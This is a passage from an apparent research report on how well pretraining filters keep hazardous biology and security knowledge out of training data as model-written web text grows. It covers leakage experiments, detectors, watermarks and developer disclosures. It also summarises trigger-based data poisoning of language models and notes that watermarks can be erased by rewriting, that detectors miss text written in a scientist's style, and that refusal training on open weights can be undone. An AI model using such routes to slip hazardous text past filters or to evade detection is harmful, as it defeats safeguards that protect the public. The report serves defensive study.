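The filtered models may also provide some evidence about scattered text. Documents that scored above 0.5 made up 0.94 percent of the main corpus and 2.02 percent of the final mixture. If they were of average length, they contained about 5.7 billion tokens. A filter that caught 98 percent of such text would have let through another 116 million tokens, spread throughout training. Yet the filtered models scored no better than chance on the completion test. The 98 percent figure is the weak point in this argument, because the filter's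 recall on ordinary web pages is unknown.

A smaller retraining test comes closer to the lower estimate. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models on general text without papers on certain subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They then retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each missing subject, repeated up to 200 times. The smallest models, with 50 million parameters, became much better at predicting text on the subject. The benefit shrank as models grew, and models with 5 billion parameters gained little. The larger models had more to catch up on because their unfiltered counterparts had trained on more text about each subject.

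### Comparison with what the filter removed

Another way to judge a dose is to compare it with the amount of text an unfiltered model learned the subject from. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without its biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens of biology, or 92 million when they had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A model that had learned biology and then been treated with RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, needed only 13 million.

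The table compares these results with the retraining experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Maiwald and colleagues, who removed viral proteins. The amounts of removed text are calculated from the papers' figures, and the last two assume that the removed items were of average length.

| Experiment | Removed text that the unfiltered model saw | Text used in retraining | Did the filtered model catch up? |
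|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology articles | 137 million tokens | 85 to 92 million tokens | Yes |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest protein model | About 15 billion tokens | At most 1.4 billion tokens | Almost completely |
| O'Brien and colleagues, proxy biology | About 5.7 billion tokens | 305 million tokens | No |

The Wikipedia model needed about two thirds as much biology as its unfiltered counterpart had seen, while the protein model needed less than a tenth. O'Brien and colleagues used about a twentieth, which was not enough. These ratios vary too much to give a rule, but each filtered model needed a substantial fraction of the original exposure.

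A filter with 90 percent recall leaves a tenth of that exposure in place, which can be a lot of text in a large training run. If 0.94 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus contained proxy biology, such a filter would let through 9.4 billion tokens of it, written by people and models combined. That is more proxy biology text than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on. A filtered model trained at this scale might therefore learn as much proxy biology as their unfiltered one, though less than an unfiltered model of its own size. Even with 98 percent recall, 1.9 billion tokens would remain. As training sets grow, developers need better filters to keep a subject out to the same degree.

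### Hazardous human text that the same filter misses

Hazard filters also miss human-written text, and this may matter more than anything models add. The ratio between the two kinds of missed text is:

model-written ÷ human-written = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × H × M

Here s is the model-written share of the corpus. H is the rate of hazardous material in model-written text divided by the rate in human text. M is the filter's miss rate on hazardous model-written text divided by its miss rate on hazardous human text.

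If both kinds of text contain the same proportion of hazardous material and the filter works equally well on both, H and M are both 1. With a quarter of the corpus model-written, the ratio is then 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one third. In the example with one hazardous token in a million, 250,000 model-written hazardous tokens and 750,000 human-written ones get through, the same total as if people had written the whole corpus. In a corpus of fixed size, model-written text raises the total only if H × M is greater than 1. At a one-quarter share, it contributes more of the total than human text does only if H × M is greater than 3.

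The table keeps the human text at 750,000 missed tokens and varies the assumptions about model-written text.

| Model-written text compared with human text | Ratio of missed text | Total missed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often hazardous, missed equally often | 0.17 | 875,000 |
| No difference | 0.33 | 1 million |
| Half as often hazardous, missed five times as often | 0.83 | 1.4 million |
| Equally hazardous, missed three times as often | 1 | 1.5 million |
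| Equally hazardous, missed five times as often | 1.7 | 2 million |
| Three times as often hazardous, missed three times as often | 3 | 3 million |

If a filter misses hazardous text more often when a model wrote it, the most plausible reason is that the model reworded its source. A word list could easily miss three or five times as many plain-language explainers as technical papers. A trained classifier probably wouldn't, since rewording had little effect on the classifiers in *SkillScreen*. There is less reason to expect hazardous material to be more common in model-written text overall, because so much of that text is advertising for small businesses.

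A larger share of model-written text would also change the ratio. If models wrote half of the corpus, as they do with new English articles, and the two kinds of text were otherwise the same, the ratio would be 1.

A developer may also train on more text because models have made the web larger. The 250,000 tokens would then add to the human text instead of replacing some of it, and the total would rise by a third even if the filter worked equally well on human and model-written text.

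### From tokens to facts

The effect of extra text also depends on how often it repeats the same facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied this by taking thousands of trivia questions and counting, for each one, the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

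BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000. The count overstates how often the model saw each fact, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents therefore correspond to about three clear statements of the fact.

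People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that models don't miss rare facts simply because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested cause and effect by deleting all the documents they had counted for a sample of questions and training a new model with 4.8 billion parameters. It did much worse than the original model on questions that had lost many documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had lost few, because the original had rarely answered those correctly either.

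Newer models are better at answering questions about rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well, which looks far too pessimistic after the results in *Blind Men and the Elephant* and *LMEnt*. An amount of hazardous text that was too small for a model to learn from in 2022 may be enough for a current one.

BLOOM's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. On that trend, adding a third more documents would raise accuracy by just over one point, and doubling them would raise it by three. If human pages that state a fact already get past the filter, a few model-written pages will therefore make little difference. Model-written pages matter most when they state a fact missing from the human text that got through.

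If stating a fact takes 100 tokens, the two estimates of 250,000 and 25 million tokens equal 2,500 and 250,000 statements. The table shows how many facts a model could learn if those statements were spread evenly across the facts. The figures of 300 and 1,000 mentions come from the small models in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*.

| Mentions needed per fact | Facts learned from 250,000 tokens | Facts learned from 25 million tokens |
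|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 300 | 8 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 250 |

Real text covers facts much less evenly. Most statements would be about well-known facts, while many rare facts would appear once or not at all, and some statements would be wrong. The table still shows why missed pages matter more for a filter aimed at a few dozen critical facts than for one aimed at all of virology. A few hundred missed pages could restore several of the critical facts if those pages happened to repeat them, but they would hardly affect a model's general knowledge of viruses.

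### Why 250 poisoned documents are a different case

An attacker can poison training data by adding documents that teach a model a hidden response, such as producing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed stayed roughly constant, at about 250, across models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on more ordinary text.

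If the same were true of hazardous knowledge, 200 missed pages would be alarming in a corpus of any size. Shilov and colleagues extend the result to hazardous documents that a filter has mislabelled as harmless, and conclude that larger models need more accurate filters.

A trigger, however, is much easier to learn than a subject. Every poisoned document teaches the same link between a phrase and a response, and the attacker can choose a phrase that ordinary text never uses, so nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. A subject consists of thousands of facts, and a model has to connect many of them before it can give useful help. If 250 documents each stated one of 1,000 facts, at least three quarters of the facts would be missing. A trigger is more like a single fact that many pages repeat in much the same way, which a model might learn about as easily.

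Experiments on whole subjects do not fit the idea that a constant number of missed documents is enough to teach a model what was removed. If it were, the larger filtered models that Rathi and Radford trained should have caught up with the unfiltered ones in medicine, but they fell further behind. They did get better at medicine in absolute terms, so Shilov and colleagues' conclusion about accurate filters may still be right, even if the poisoning result is not the best argument for it.

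### What happens when a known share gets through

Shilov and colleagues deliberately let some unwanted text past a filter to measure the effect. They used simple children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to produce a model that knew no Spanish. They varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed and measured how well models with 64 million parameters predicted Spanish text. Predictions improved quickly when even a small share got through.

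The amounts were large by the standards of a web crawl. The collection contained about 720 million tokens of Spanish, so a filter that missed 1 percent let through 7.2 million, about 1.5 percent of everything the model trained on. That is roughly 6,000 times the concentration in the estimate of 25 million tokens in 10 trillion. Spanish is also easier to learn from scattered text, because the same common words and grammar recur throughout, whereas a model learns little about one laboratory technique from a document on another.

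In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 80 million tokens on four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. They removed the labels from half of all the text, so the filter missed half of the special material, or about 10 million tokens on each subject.

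Each filtered model was scored by comparing it with an unfiltered model at different points in the unfiltered model's training. A score of 0.85 means that the filtered model predicted text on a subject as well as the unfiltered model did after 85 percent of its training. The models whose filter removed half of the material scored 0.85 on average, so the filtering held them back only slightly.

General language skills account for part of that score. In a similar test with children's stories, models that had seen no stories on a removed topic still scored 0.78. The first result still suggests that a model learns more from the first half of the text on a subject than from the second. A filter that removes most of the text on a subject may therefore remove a much smaller share of the knowledge.

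Roland and colleagues' main experiments provide some reassurance. The researchers removed all the papers on a subject but did not screen ordinary web pages, some of which must have discussed viruses or computer security. The filtered models still fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects as model size grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Occasional web pages evidently did not replace specialist papers, at least for predicting the text of other specialist papers.

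### Keeping hazardous knowledge in removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues propose a training method that depends less on catching every document. They reserve a small set of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as harmless trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off.
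- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

The labelled examples train the reserved parameters to handle the unwanted subject, so unlabelled text on the same subject also changes mostly those parameters. Setting them to zero after training therefore removes much of what the model learned from documents the labelling missed, along with what it learned from the labelled ones.

In the test with Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, the method blocked more than 99 percent of the effect of the missed text. Larger models retained a smaller share of that effect than smaller ones, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

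On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than either version of the filter. It also preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, which discarded the articles on those subjects. The model needed 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

Roland and colleagues developed a related method that adds a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject. With half of the labels missing, the model scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects after they removed the modules, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, it scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the modules before release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

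These methods could help against reabsorption because they limit the damage from text that a classifier misses. However, in both tests with missing labels, the unlabelled text was a random sample, so it closely resembled the labelled text. A beginner's guide written by a chatbot might differ so much from the labelled papers that the model would learn it with its ordinary parameters. The Wikipedia results are somewhat encouraging because the missed biology was in articles on other subjects, but those articles still had an encyclopedia's style.

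A developer who discovers hazardous knowledge in a model only after training has fewer options. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways of removing a capability from a finished model, using harmless capabilities as substitutes for dangerous ones. No method met all three criteria for success, which were to withstand retraining, withstand direct parameter edits that disable refusals, and leave the model's other skills intact.

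### A direct test

Neither the filtering experiments nor these leakage experiments compared a model trained on an early crawl with one trained on a late crawl, using the same hazard filter on both.

Such a test would need at least four models, one filtered and one unfiltered for each crawl. Without the unfiltered pair, researchers could mistake a general change in the web for a failure of the filter. The effect of interest is:

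(late filtered − early filtered) − (late unfiltered − early unfiltered)

If the filtered models' scores rose by five points between crawls and the unfiltered models' scores rose by four, only the one-point difference would suggest that the filter had become less effective. Both crawls should also date from after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which led people to write a lot more about viruses online.

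A well-funded research group could afford this. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 hours of processor time, so four such models would cost about $250,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. O'Brien and colleagues' contract for all their pretraining came to $476,000.

A test on models of that size could still miss an effect that matters in larger ones. With 550 billion training tokens, a hazardous fraction of one in ten thousand and a filter with 90 percent recall, only 1.4 million hazardous model-written tokens would get through the filter. For proxy biology, the figure could be as high as 130 million, so the test would be more informative about a broad subject than about rare facts. People also write about new techniques, so a difference between the crawls would not prove that models had caused it.

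Researchers could measure this amount more directly by adding known quantities of text to a filtered corpus. They could use current models to rewrite the proxy papers as ordinary web articles, then scatter 250,000, 2.5 million, 25 million or 250 million tokens of the articles through the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* did something similar with invented knowledge. Researchers could also give one model the same articles all at once at the end of training, to test how far results from concentrated retraining apply to text scattered through a crawl.

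## Can detectors of synthetic text close the route?

Detectors can only partly close the route. The best ones now catch nearly all ordinary English prose that a model wrote from scratch, but they don't measure whether a page is hazardous. A developer who removed every flagged page would lose a great deal of harmless text and keep the hazardous pages that people wrote. Detectors are more useful for choosing which pages to check more carefully for hazards.

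### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a second model can usually predict their prose better than a person's. But a page on an unusual subject contains surprising words whoever wrote it. Binoculars, one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, corrects for this with a pair of language models:

score = how surprising the actual words are / how surprising the other model's predicted words would be

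Binoculars scores a text by dividing how surprising it is to one language model by how surprising a second model's next-word predictions are to the first. A low score suggests a model wrote the text. On an unusual subject both numbers rise, so the score stays about the same. Binoculars doesn't learn from labelled examples, so in principle it should work on a new model's prose without retraining.

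Other detectors, including the commercial Pangram and the related open-weight Open Pangram, are classifiers trained on texts of known authorship. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram's makers reduce false alarms by repeatedly retraining it on difficult examples.

A trained classifier can fail on text that differs from its examples. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) trained five classifiers on answers from people and from older models. When each classifier compared a human answer with a model-written one from the collection it was trained on, it scored the model-written answer higher at least 99.4 percent of the time. All five did worse on a different collection.

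General-purpose models can now detect synthetic text too. Desai and colleagues gave several of them documents and asked who wrote each one. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97 percent of the texts that a model had written entirely. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram.

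### Old detectors and new models

DeGenTWeb, the method He and Govindan used to find machine-written sites, shows how quickly a detector can become outdated. The detector Binoculars makes too many mistakes on single pages, so they combined its scores for 15 pages from each site. In their main test, the combined scores wrongly flagged about 0.12 percent of sites from 2014 and missed about 1.5 percent of the machine-written sites they had created. One of the wrongly flagged sites hosts the Bible, which language models predict well because their training data often includes it.

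DeGenTWeb failed on newer models. After the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, DeGenTWeb missed all 67 sites that He and Govindan made with it. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, although they made only seven with each. The typical page from the old Wix builder had a Binoculars score of 0.86, compared with 0.97 for the new one, which is in the human range.

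He and Govindan then ran Pangram on 660 of the new Wix posts and 660 pages from 2014. It classified all 1,320 correctly, whereas Binoculars would have misclassified 37.5 percent even at the best possible threshold. But this small test cost about $100, and at that price checking 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

Trained classifiers also become outdated, but their makers can retrain them. Pangram (2026) lists better recall on Claude 4.7 and on GPT-5.4 and later models among the improvements in version 3.3 of its detector. Outdated detectors are less of a problem for a developer than for a teacher marking an essay today, because the developer can rescan old crawls with the newest detector before each training run. That detector still has to recognise older models' prose, since pages written by those models remain online.

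### Accuracy in other people's tests

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041 percent and a miss rate of 0.34 percent. These are Pangram's own figures. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* says the false positive rate comes from a million English samples of FineWeb, which would make it more relevant to training data than a test on student essays.

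Independent tests support the low false positive rate. Visokay and colleagues ran the detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. An earlier version of the detector did similarly well in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago audit of four detectors. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes the audit's finding of "essentially zero" false positives and false negatives on medium-length to long passages.

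The miss rate varies more. Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram 4 on RAID, a collection of texts mostly from 2023-era models. It missed 36 percent of the texts that Open Pangram had missed and 4 percent of those that Open Pangram had caught. Since Open Pangram caught 72 percent, Pangram 4's overall miss rate was:

0.28 × 0.36 + 0.72 × 0.04 = 0.13, or 13 percent

That is far above the company's figure, so Pangram 4's recall evidently depends on which models and kinds of text a test includes.

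Detection also depends on the instructions given to the model. Epoch AI had three leading models write 500-word passages, either from a short request or in imitation of a particular author, and ran them through the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. The detectors caught at least 99 percent of the passages from short requests. They missed between 10 and 18 percent of the imitations overall, and 24 to 29 percent of those in the style of a scientist.

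A site owner who wants an article on bacteria is more likely to give the model a short prompt than five papers to imitate. Detectors should therefore catch most ordinary model-written explainers, including scientific ones. Someone who wanted hazardous text to reach a corpus could make detection harder by asking the model to write in a scientist's style.

Visokay and colleagues measured recall on other kinds of text:

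| Kind of text | Binoculars | Open Pangram | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully model-written English, mostly from 2023-era models | 73% | 72% | 87% |
| Fully model-written text in other languages | 15% | 36% | 71% |
| English texts that people wrote together with a model | 34% | 94% | Not reported |

Short passages are even harder to detect because they contain less evidence. In a test cited by He and Govindan, Binoculars missed 4 percent of 256-token texts and 20 percent of 128-token texts. A detector that would catch a long article could therefore miss a hazardous fragment in a brief comment.

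Detectors do not reliably flag text that a model has edited, and it is not clear whether such text should count as synthetic. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged about 80 percent of academic texts that a model had refined, and GPTZero about 48 percent. Some detectors label such text "mixed", and a developer must decide whether to treat that label as a positive result. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged very few essays from before ChatGPT, but many more when "mixed" verdicts also counted as flags.

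*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's model card excludes AI translations and reference sections from the detector's intended use and warns of errors when text is extracted from PDFs. Scientific papers contain long reference sections and often circulate as PDFs, so a developer would need to clean their text carefully before using the detector.

### How much model-written text remains

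Suppose that a developer has 1,000 pages, of which models wrote 250, and removes everything that a detector flags. The detector has 60 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate:

- Model-written pages left: 250 × 0.40 = 100
- Human-written pages left: 750 × 0.99 = 742.5
- Model-written share of what remains: 100 / 842.5 = 0.12, or 12 percent

The detector has roughly halved the model-written share, and about 95 percent of the pages it removed were model-written.

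The next table repeats the calculation with measured error rates, again assuming that models wrote a quarter of the pages.

| Detector and source of the error rates | Recall | False positive rate | Model-written share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram on English-only text, Visokay and colleagues | 72.5% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Pangram 4, Visokay and colleagues | 87% | 0.01% | 4% |
| Pangram 4.1, Desai and colleagues | 97% | At most 0.01% | 1% |
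| Pangram 4, Glickenhaus and colleagues | 99.66% | 0.0041% | 0.1% |

False positives matter more in older crawls, which contain less model-written text. In early 2023, about 2 percent of pages were model-written. At that share, a detector with 60 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would remove 12 model-written pages and about 10 human-written ones from every 1,000.

A false positive rate measured on clean test documents can also understate the rate on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of human-written English test texts, but its false positive rate on real English-only pages was 4.5 percent. When pages mixing English with another language were counted too, the rate reached 12.9 percent on the most heavily linked sites, which include some of the web's most useful reference material.

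### Watermarks

The company that runs a model can watermark text as the model produces it, so nobody has to infer authorship from style. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, and a random number normally determines which one it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers can't see any difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices that key would produce.

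A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a passage contains 20 points where two words would do equally well. A person's choices will match the key about half the time, so the probability of all 20 matching by luck is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If all 20 match and an editor then rewords half of those points, about 15 will still match, but 15 or more matches would occur by luck about 2 percent of the time. In a passage with 100 such points, rewording half would leave about 75 matches, and 75 or more would occur by luck in fewer than one in a million passages.

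Factual passages give a model fewer choices of wording. A name, a number or a line of working code may have only one correct form, which leaves no room for a watermark. Hazardous technical detail would therefore carry less of the watermark than the explanation around it. Anthropic also acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark. A site that rewrote one model's article with another company's model could easily erase the original watermark, though the second model might add its own.

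Watermarks are becoming more common because the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have committed to a code of practice for marking it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has released its text watermark as open-source software. But watermarks can't identify the unmarked model-written text that was put on the web in earlier years.

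Open-weight models are an important gap in watermarking. Anthropic applies its mark when the model chooses each word, a step it controls on its own servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls that step and can leave the mark out. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code suggested building a mark into such models' parameters during training. Even then, someone could retrain the model or have another model rewrite its output to remove the mark.

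A developer would also need access to each company's detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of its detector for organisations such as regulators, media outlets and independent researchers, and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output. The listed groups don't include developers who want to screen training data. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) points out that most people can't test for the mark.

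Access to detectors may improve. The law firm Freshfields explains that the final code requires providers to offer a detection tool, in principle for free, and is meant to let people check content without running every provider's detector. But a free tool for checking single documents might not be practical for a billion pages. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, notes that the code leaves the detection of unmarked text optional, on the grounds that the methods are too immature.

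### Authorship and hazard

Even a perfect detector of synthetic text would leave most hazardous text in place if people wrote most of it. In the earlier estimate for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a hazard filter with 90 percent recall missed 250,000 hazardous tokens written by models and 750,000 written by people. The table shows how different measures would change those amounts.

| Measure | Hazardous tokens from models | Hazardous tokens from people | Total |
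|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard filter alone, 90% recall | 250,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Add a detector with 60% recall and 1% false positives | 100,000 | 742,500 | 842,500 |
| Add a perfect detector | 0 | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| Add a perfect detector and refill the corpus with human text | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Raise the hazard filter's recall to 95%, without a detector | 125,000 | 375,000 | 500,000 |

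Under these assumptions, a modest improvement to the hazard filter keeps out more hazardous material than a perfect detector does. If the developer replaces the removed pages with human-written ones filtered the same way, the detector has no net effect, because the new pages bring in as much hazardous material as the detector removed.

Detection would help more if hazardous material were especially common in model-written text, or if the hazard filter missed such material there especially often. In the most pessimistic case considered earlier, model-written text accounted for 2.25 million of the 3 million missed tokens, so a perfect detector would remove three quarters of them.

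Even an accurate detector would remove a very large amount of harmless text. If one model-written page in a million is hazardous, and the hazard filter already catches 90 percent of those pages, a detector would have to remove about 10 million model-written pages to eliminate one hazardous page that the filter had missed. Most of the pages removed would be advertisements, recipes and articles that a developer might not miss much, but they would also include useful explanations and pages whose owners had used a model only to improve the English.

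The cleaning steps listed for Olmo 3 do not check whether a model wrote the text. Some developers add model-written text deliberately, as Nvidia did in Nemotron-CC, so a blanket rule against it would exclude material they had paid to produce.

### Stricter hazard screening of flagged pages

A developer can keep most model-written pages and apply a stricter hazard filter to the ones a detector flags. Suppose that the normal filter catches 90 percent of hazardous pages and a stricter setting catches 98 percent but also removes more harmless pages. If the detector has 60 percent recall, then of every 100 hazardous model-written pages:

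- The strict setting screens 60 and misses 1.2.
- The normal setting screens 40 and misses 4.
- The total missed is 5.2, compared with 10 under the normal setting alone.

With a detector that has 97 percent recall, the total falls to about 2.2. These figures assume that the detector's errors are unrelated to the hazard filter's. If both are unreliable on the same pages, such as short fragments, the benefit will be smaller.

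False positives do little harm in this approach, because a wrongly flagged human-written page only undergoes a stricter check. The approach could also help catch plain-language rewrites that the word list in O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter misses, because a developer could send every page the detector flags straight to the classifier. For a 2026 crawl, this might mean classifying a quarter of the pages or more instead of about 8 percent, but ModernBERT-Large is small enough that a large developer should be able to afford the extra computation.

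### Detection only in sensitive subjects

Running detectors only on pages about subjects such as virology and computer security would cost less and remove less harmless text. If a word list like O'Brien and colleagues' flagged 8.42 percent of an average crawl's 1.59 billion eligible pages, about 134 million pages would need checking. The costs below use prices from He and Govindan for Binoculars and from Desai and colleagues for the other two detectors.

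| Detector | Cost per 1,000 documents | Whole crawl | Pages on the sensitive subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | $0.20 | $320,000 | $27,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $27 | $43 million | $3.6 million |
| Pangram 4.1 | $376 | $600 million | $50 million |

Shorter pages would cost less to check than Desai and colleagues' documents, which averaged 751 words, and a large customer could presumably negotiate a discount. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that the price rose two- to tenfold with Pangram 4, depending on document length.

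Open Pangram is a cheaper option. Visokay and colleagues ran it at about 30 texts a second, so 100 copies could process an average crawl in six days. A developer could also have an expensive detector label a sample and train a small classifier to imitate it, just as FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on Llama's quality scores.

However, removing every flagged page on a sensitive subject would discard a lot of valuable biology text. Scientists now use models to help write most biology papers, and a sensitive detector would flag many of them even though their facts come mainly from the scientists.

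Desai and colleagues tested a possible way to separate such cases by asking models to judge who had come up with a document's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) as well as who had written its prose. GPT-6.1 Sol was right about the ideas 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for IdeaLens, a detector trained for the purpose. A developer could use such a test to keep papers that scientists wrote and a model polished.

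But a test of ideas would also let through many cases of paraphrase laundering, because when a model rewords a person's account of a dangerous technique, the ideas are still the person's. The developer would therefore still need to screen pages for hazards, whatever the test's result.

### Using older crawls for sensitive subjects

A developer could avoid detectors altogether by taking pages on sensitive subjects only from crawls made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This would leave plenty of material, since 35 of the 71 crawls that Visokay and colleagues studied predate the release. The method adds almost no expense, works equally well in every language and stays accurate as new models appear. It would also exclude hazardous pages that people have published since the release, but not those published earlier.

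The developer must use the date of the crawl rather than the date on the page. He and Govindan had to discard 2.5 percent of page dates as clearly wrong, and they warn that publishers may falsify dates. A site's age is an even worse guide. 68 percent of the machine-written sites they found through Bing had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. One address belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, in 1997 and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

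An old page can also gain new text. Desai and colleagues found web snippets dated before 2022 that had AI-written summaries attached, and excluded them from their measurements. A copy of a page saved in 2026 can contain an AI-written summary that a copy saved in 2021 could not.

The main drawback is that the model's science would be out of date. A model trained this way in late 2026 would have no web text from the past four years on the chosen subjects, and the gap would grow every year. In computer security, it would not know about recent flaws or how to fix them. In biology, it would not know about new treatments or newly identified pathogens, nor about new techniques that the developer might want to leave out. A developer could fill some of the gap with recent journal articles and official databases, screened separately for hazards.

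The date limit also depends on recognising which pages concern a sensitive subject. If a developer identifies them with a word list, a new explainer that avoids the technical terms will count as an ordinary page and enter the training data from the latest crawl. A classifier based on meaning would catch more such explainers, but it would have to be broad enough to include pages that mention the subject only in passing. Broadening it would also remove more pages of recent science from the training data.

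## Why does one developer's filtering depend on what other developers release?

A developer can choose its own filters and the dates of the crawls it uses, but it has no say over what other companies' models write on the web. The two combine as follows:

hazardous text in the corpus = filter's miss rate × (hazardous text by people + hazardous text by models)

The developer controls the miss rate, but inside the brackets it controls only what its own earlier models wrote. Since the two factors multiply, a better filter also makes the developer less dependent on others. If other companies' models add 1,000 hazardous pages to a crawl, a filter that misses 10 percent lets in 100 of them, while one that misses 2 percent lets in 20. But the miss rate can also depend on other companies if their models reword hazardous material in ways the filter doesn't recognise.

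### What a release adds to the web

A model that never learned a hazardous fact can't state it from memory, however a user asks, but it can repeat it from a document in its prompt. A model trained without a hazard filter may have learned the fact but refuse to state it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an input filter, which screens users' messages, and reports that it refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. In xAI's tests of harmful chat requests, users' jailbreaks succeeded 1 or 2 percent of the time. The model failed 30 percent of the time on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent.

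Refusals are much less reliable once a model's weights are public. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people can often undo refusal training cheaply by retraining the model, and can often remove safety classifiers too. If users ask a closed model for hazardous text a million times and it complies once in every 1,000 requests, it writes 1,000 hazardous answers. An open-weight model without refusals would write 10,000 in response to only 10,000 requests.

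These answers reach another developer's crawl only if someone publishes them, so a company's rules for sharing conversations matter too. A closed chatbot with a public share button could add more hazardous text to the web than an open-weight model that people use privately.

A company can also postpone releasing a model's weights, as the Chinese developer Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But other companies' open-weight models may soon catch up with a closed model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Refusals by closed models may therefore delay some hazardous text rather than prevent it.

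### What developers report about their filters

Maiwald and colleagues call pretraining filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, but companies' own documents give few details about it and often leave it unclear which subjects a filter covers.

OpenAI is among the developers that describe their filtering more specifically. In the documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models, it reports filtering trillions of tokens for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the gpt-oss models, adds that OpenAI used only about half of the text from several biology datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much text the filters removed or what share of the hazardous text they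 caught.

OpenAI's descriptions of its later closed models are vaguer. *GPT-5* mentions safety classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data, and its only example is sexual material, including content involving minors. That wording could cover text about weapons, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI removed any.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is similarly brief, listing "safety filtering" among the steps for preparing data without naming weapons as a target. Anthropic has published more about its method, in a post by Chen and colleagues about their experiment, but they don't state there whether the company filters the data for its released Claude models the same way.

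Companies also filter different subjects. OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss focused on biology, whereas Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from some of the training data for its latest open-weight model. A developer worried about biological knowledge returning through model-written web text gains little from a competitor's cyber filter.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

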